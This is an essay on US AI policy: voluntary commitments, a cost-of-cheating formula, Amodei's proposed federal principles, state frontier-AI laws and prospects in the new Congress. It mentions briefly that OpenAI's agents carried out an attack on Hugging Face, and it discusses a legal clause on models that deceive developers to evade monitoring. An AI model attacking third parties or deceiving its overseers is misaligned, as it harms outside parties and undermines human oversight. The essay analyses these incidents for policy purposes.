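In 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the Biden White House to test their models for dangerous abilities and share information about risks. The Center for AI Safety welcomed the commitments in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped they would lead to something binding. Later that year, an executive order required companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A president can revoke an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law.

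Voluntary promises also bind only the companies that make them. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories, although Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison. A company founded next year would have no obligations under the accord.

Then there is the temptation to cheat. Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking a promise, for instance by skipping a test and releasing a model early. Let *d* be the chance that somebody finds out and *P* the total cost to the company if they do, including fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Breaking the promise pays if

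*G* > *d* × *P*

If, hypothetically, an early release is worth $100 million and the chance of discovery, *d*, is one half, the penalty *P* has to exceed $200 million before keeping the promise is more profitable than breaking it. The accord has no fines, so *P* consists of damage to the company's reputation and whatever the courts might add. Embedded evaluators raise *d*, and a law can raise *P*. The two work better together because even a heavy fine won't deter violations that nobody can detect. A rule for an industry has to work for its least scrupulous company, even though many people at these companies would keep their word when breaking it was more profitable.

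In November, Amodei set out what he wanted from Congress. He continued to reject a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. His outline for a law has five principles, and some already have a partial counterpart:

| Amodei's principle | What comes closest to it so far |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | published safety frameworks under state laws |
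| Testing and auditing | the accord's auditors, and Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | proposals only |
| Pacing the frontier | proposals only, such as OpenAI's capability limits |

The first three would mostly make existing practice mandatory. The last two would be new, and they address the reason Amodei gave in September for slowing down. They are also the hardest to write, because a legislator would have to define how much of its own research an AI system may do. Kaplan's article in December showed that even agreeing on a measure of progress is difficult. Amodei calls the outline "early" and says Anthropic has taken some first steps towards following it voluntarily.

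Amodei also answered Sacks's charge that the companies wanted an approval process in place of product liability. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that complying with an AI law "should not protect AI companies from liability". He wants both regulation and liability, and thinks neither is enough alone. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. If Anthropic sticks to this position in private lobbying, the charge that it is accepting safety rules in exchange for legal protection is much weaker.

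Liability on its own is still hard to predict. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack under a California computer crime law, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and cited uncertainty over which laws apply. A clear statute would tell companies in advance what counts as reasonable care. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between the companies would reduce the risks.

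### What three states require

While Congress has waited, states have passed laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report such an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law in July. It goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

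These laws apply to every company above the threshold, whether or not it signed a voluntary commitment in Washington. But a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and far less for Anthropic or OpenAI, so it adds almost nothing to *P* in the formula. The laws probably work mainly by creating records that journalists, investors and plaintiffs can use.

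The July attack gives a rough idea of what the reporting rules would achieve. The deadlines start only once a company knows what happened, so they would not have started until 20 July, when OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. A 72-hour deadline would have run out on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August.

It also isn't clear that the attack would have counted as a critical safety incident under California's law. As passed in 2025, the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Whether the attack meets those conditions is debatable. Near misses give regulators the best chance to learn before serious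 harm occurs, so this seems like a real gap.

California's whistleblower protections are similarly limited. They cover staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to people with responsibility inside the company. A private evaluator such as METR is not clearly either, so the law might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers even if their account is right. A federal law that required embedded evaluators could fix this by protecting anyone who speaks to them.

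### Cost, competition and timing

Sacks put the general objection most strongly in the week before the June order, when he called "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation. Nobody defends unnecessary rules, so the more specific objections are better.

One drawback of requiring audits is the cost. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. That favours the giants, as Erick Erickson argued in September. A revenue threshold like New York's shields start-ups from most of the cost, but companies just above it still bear the heaviest burden relative to revenue, and a small company is exempt even if its model is very capable.

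Different state rules add to the expense. A company has to track several definitions of an incident and different deadlines, and could face incompatible audits if more states follow Illinois. Trump has long wanted one national standard for this reason. But the framework he offered Congress in March 2026 concentrated on other matters. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from June lists topics including children, creators, free speech and the workforce, but not loss of control. A national standard that overrode the state laws without replacing their frontier rules would leave the most dangerous models with less oversight than they have now.

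Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz would let Congress override the states on content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier models. This compromise looks sensible, because differing state rules cost companies most when they cover ordinary uses of AI, and mistakes there are easiest to correct.

Trump's main objection to binding rules is competition with China. That objection is much stronger against limits on the speed of AI development than against audits or reporting requirements. Reporting a break-in to a state office within 72 hours gives China no advantage, and a company that knows what its models are doing is probably also better at preventing their theft.

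The objection about premature rules is the hardest to dismiss. House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the accord that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI. California's law shows the same danger. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was a reasonable way to identify the strongest models in 2025. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that. The threshold missed some of the best models in the world after one year, which weakens the case for writing numbers into law.

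Legislators can instead write rules about process, such as a duty to assess risks and let auditors in, and leave the numbers to an agency that can update them. Such rules last longer, but companies can more easily satisfy them on paper. The agency may also struggle to hire the experts it would need. Trump's remark about how hard it is to get into these models applies to all auditors. Anthropic's June proposal, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, accepts that qualified evaluators are scarce and asks governments to help train and fund more of them. It also warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

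That warning is a reason to be cautious about any new power to block models, but the government used such a power in June without a new law. Someone who fears an overbearing state should perhaps prefer a statute with published tests and a right of appeal over a framework that officials won't release. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance prefers working with the companies to regulating them, but Anthropic lost its two best models for almost three weeks while working with the government.

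### The new Congress

Most Americans supported AI safety rules well before the incidents of 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% were more concerned that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey of just over 3,000 adults in the spring of 2025, *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

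The second question is closer to the argument that began in Doonbeg, since people had to choose between safety and speed. But it combines AI safety with data security, which is popular on its own, and it doesn't mention falling behind China. Pew's question doesn't specify a regulation, so people had to imagine their own. Both surveys are good evidence that the public doesn't share Sacks's fear of regulation in general, but much weaker evidence about limiting the speed of AI research.

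In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. Voters also sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and the ballot measures, so the results were not clearly a vote for AI safety. Still, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, so a member of Congress thinking about the next election has less reason to fear the industry's money.

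The new majority can investigate without Trump's consent. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts hearings and subpoenas. Congress could demand the unpublished testing framework, the June test results and OpenAI's instructions to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This could fill several gaps in the public evidence within months.

Passing a law is harder. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation when he signed the accord. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two thirds of each house to override him, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats don't have that many seats, so they would need many Republicans. Some might be willing, since Josh Hawley has investigated OpenAI and even Johnson wanted "some guardrails". But senators who think a company should answer questions may still oppose letting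 an agency block its products.

Congress has overridden Trump once, in his first term, when he vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020. Members of both parties think that bill has to pass each year, so it is an attractive place to attach smaller measures. The bills Amodei supports to keep advanced chips from China are natural candidates, and Mowshowitz mentions them together with the defence bill. A duty to report serious incidents might also fit. A law with all five of Amodei's principles would be much too large to pass unnoticed, and would give Trump's allies a reason to oppose the whole defence bill.

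Trump might also sign a bill. The accord refers to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If a bill did only that, Trump could say that Congress had adopted his own agreement. He could also let the bill become law without his signature, which happens if he does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session.

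In the most likely deal, Trump would get a single national standard in place of differing state laws, and Democrats would get binding rules for frontier models. The deal would probably succeed or fail on how far the federal rules override the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If they overrode only state duties that the federal law also imposes, and the federal versions were no weaker, the public would be at least as well protected as before. A broader override would replace existing laws with promises about what a federal agency might do later.
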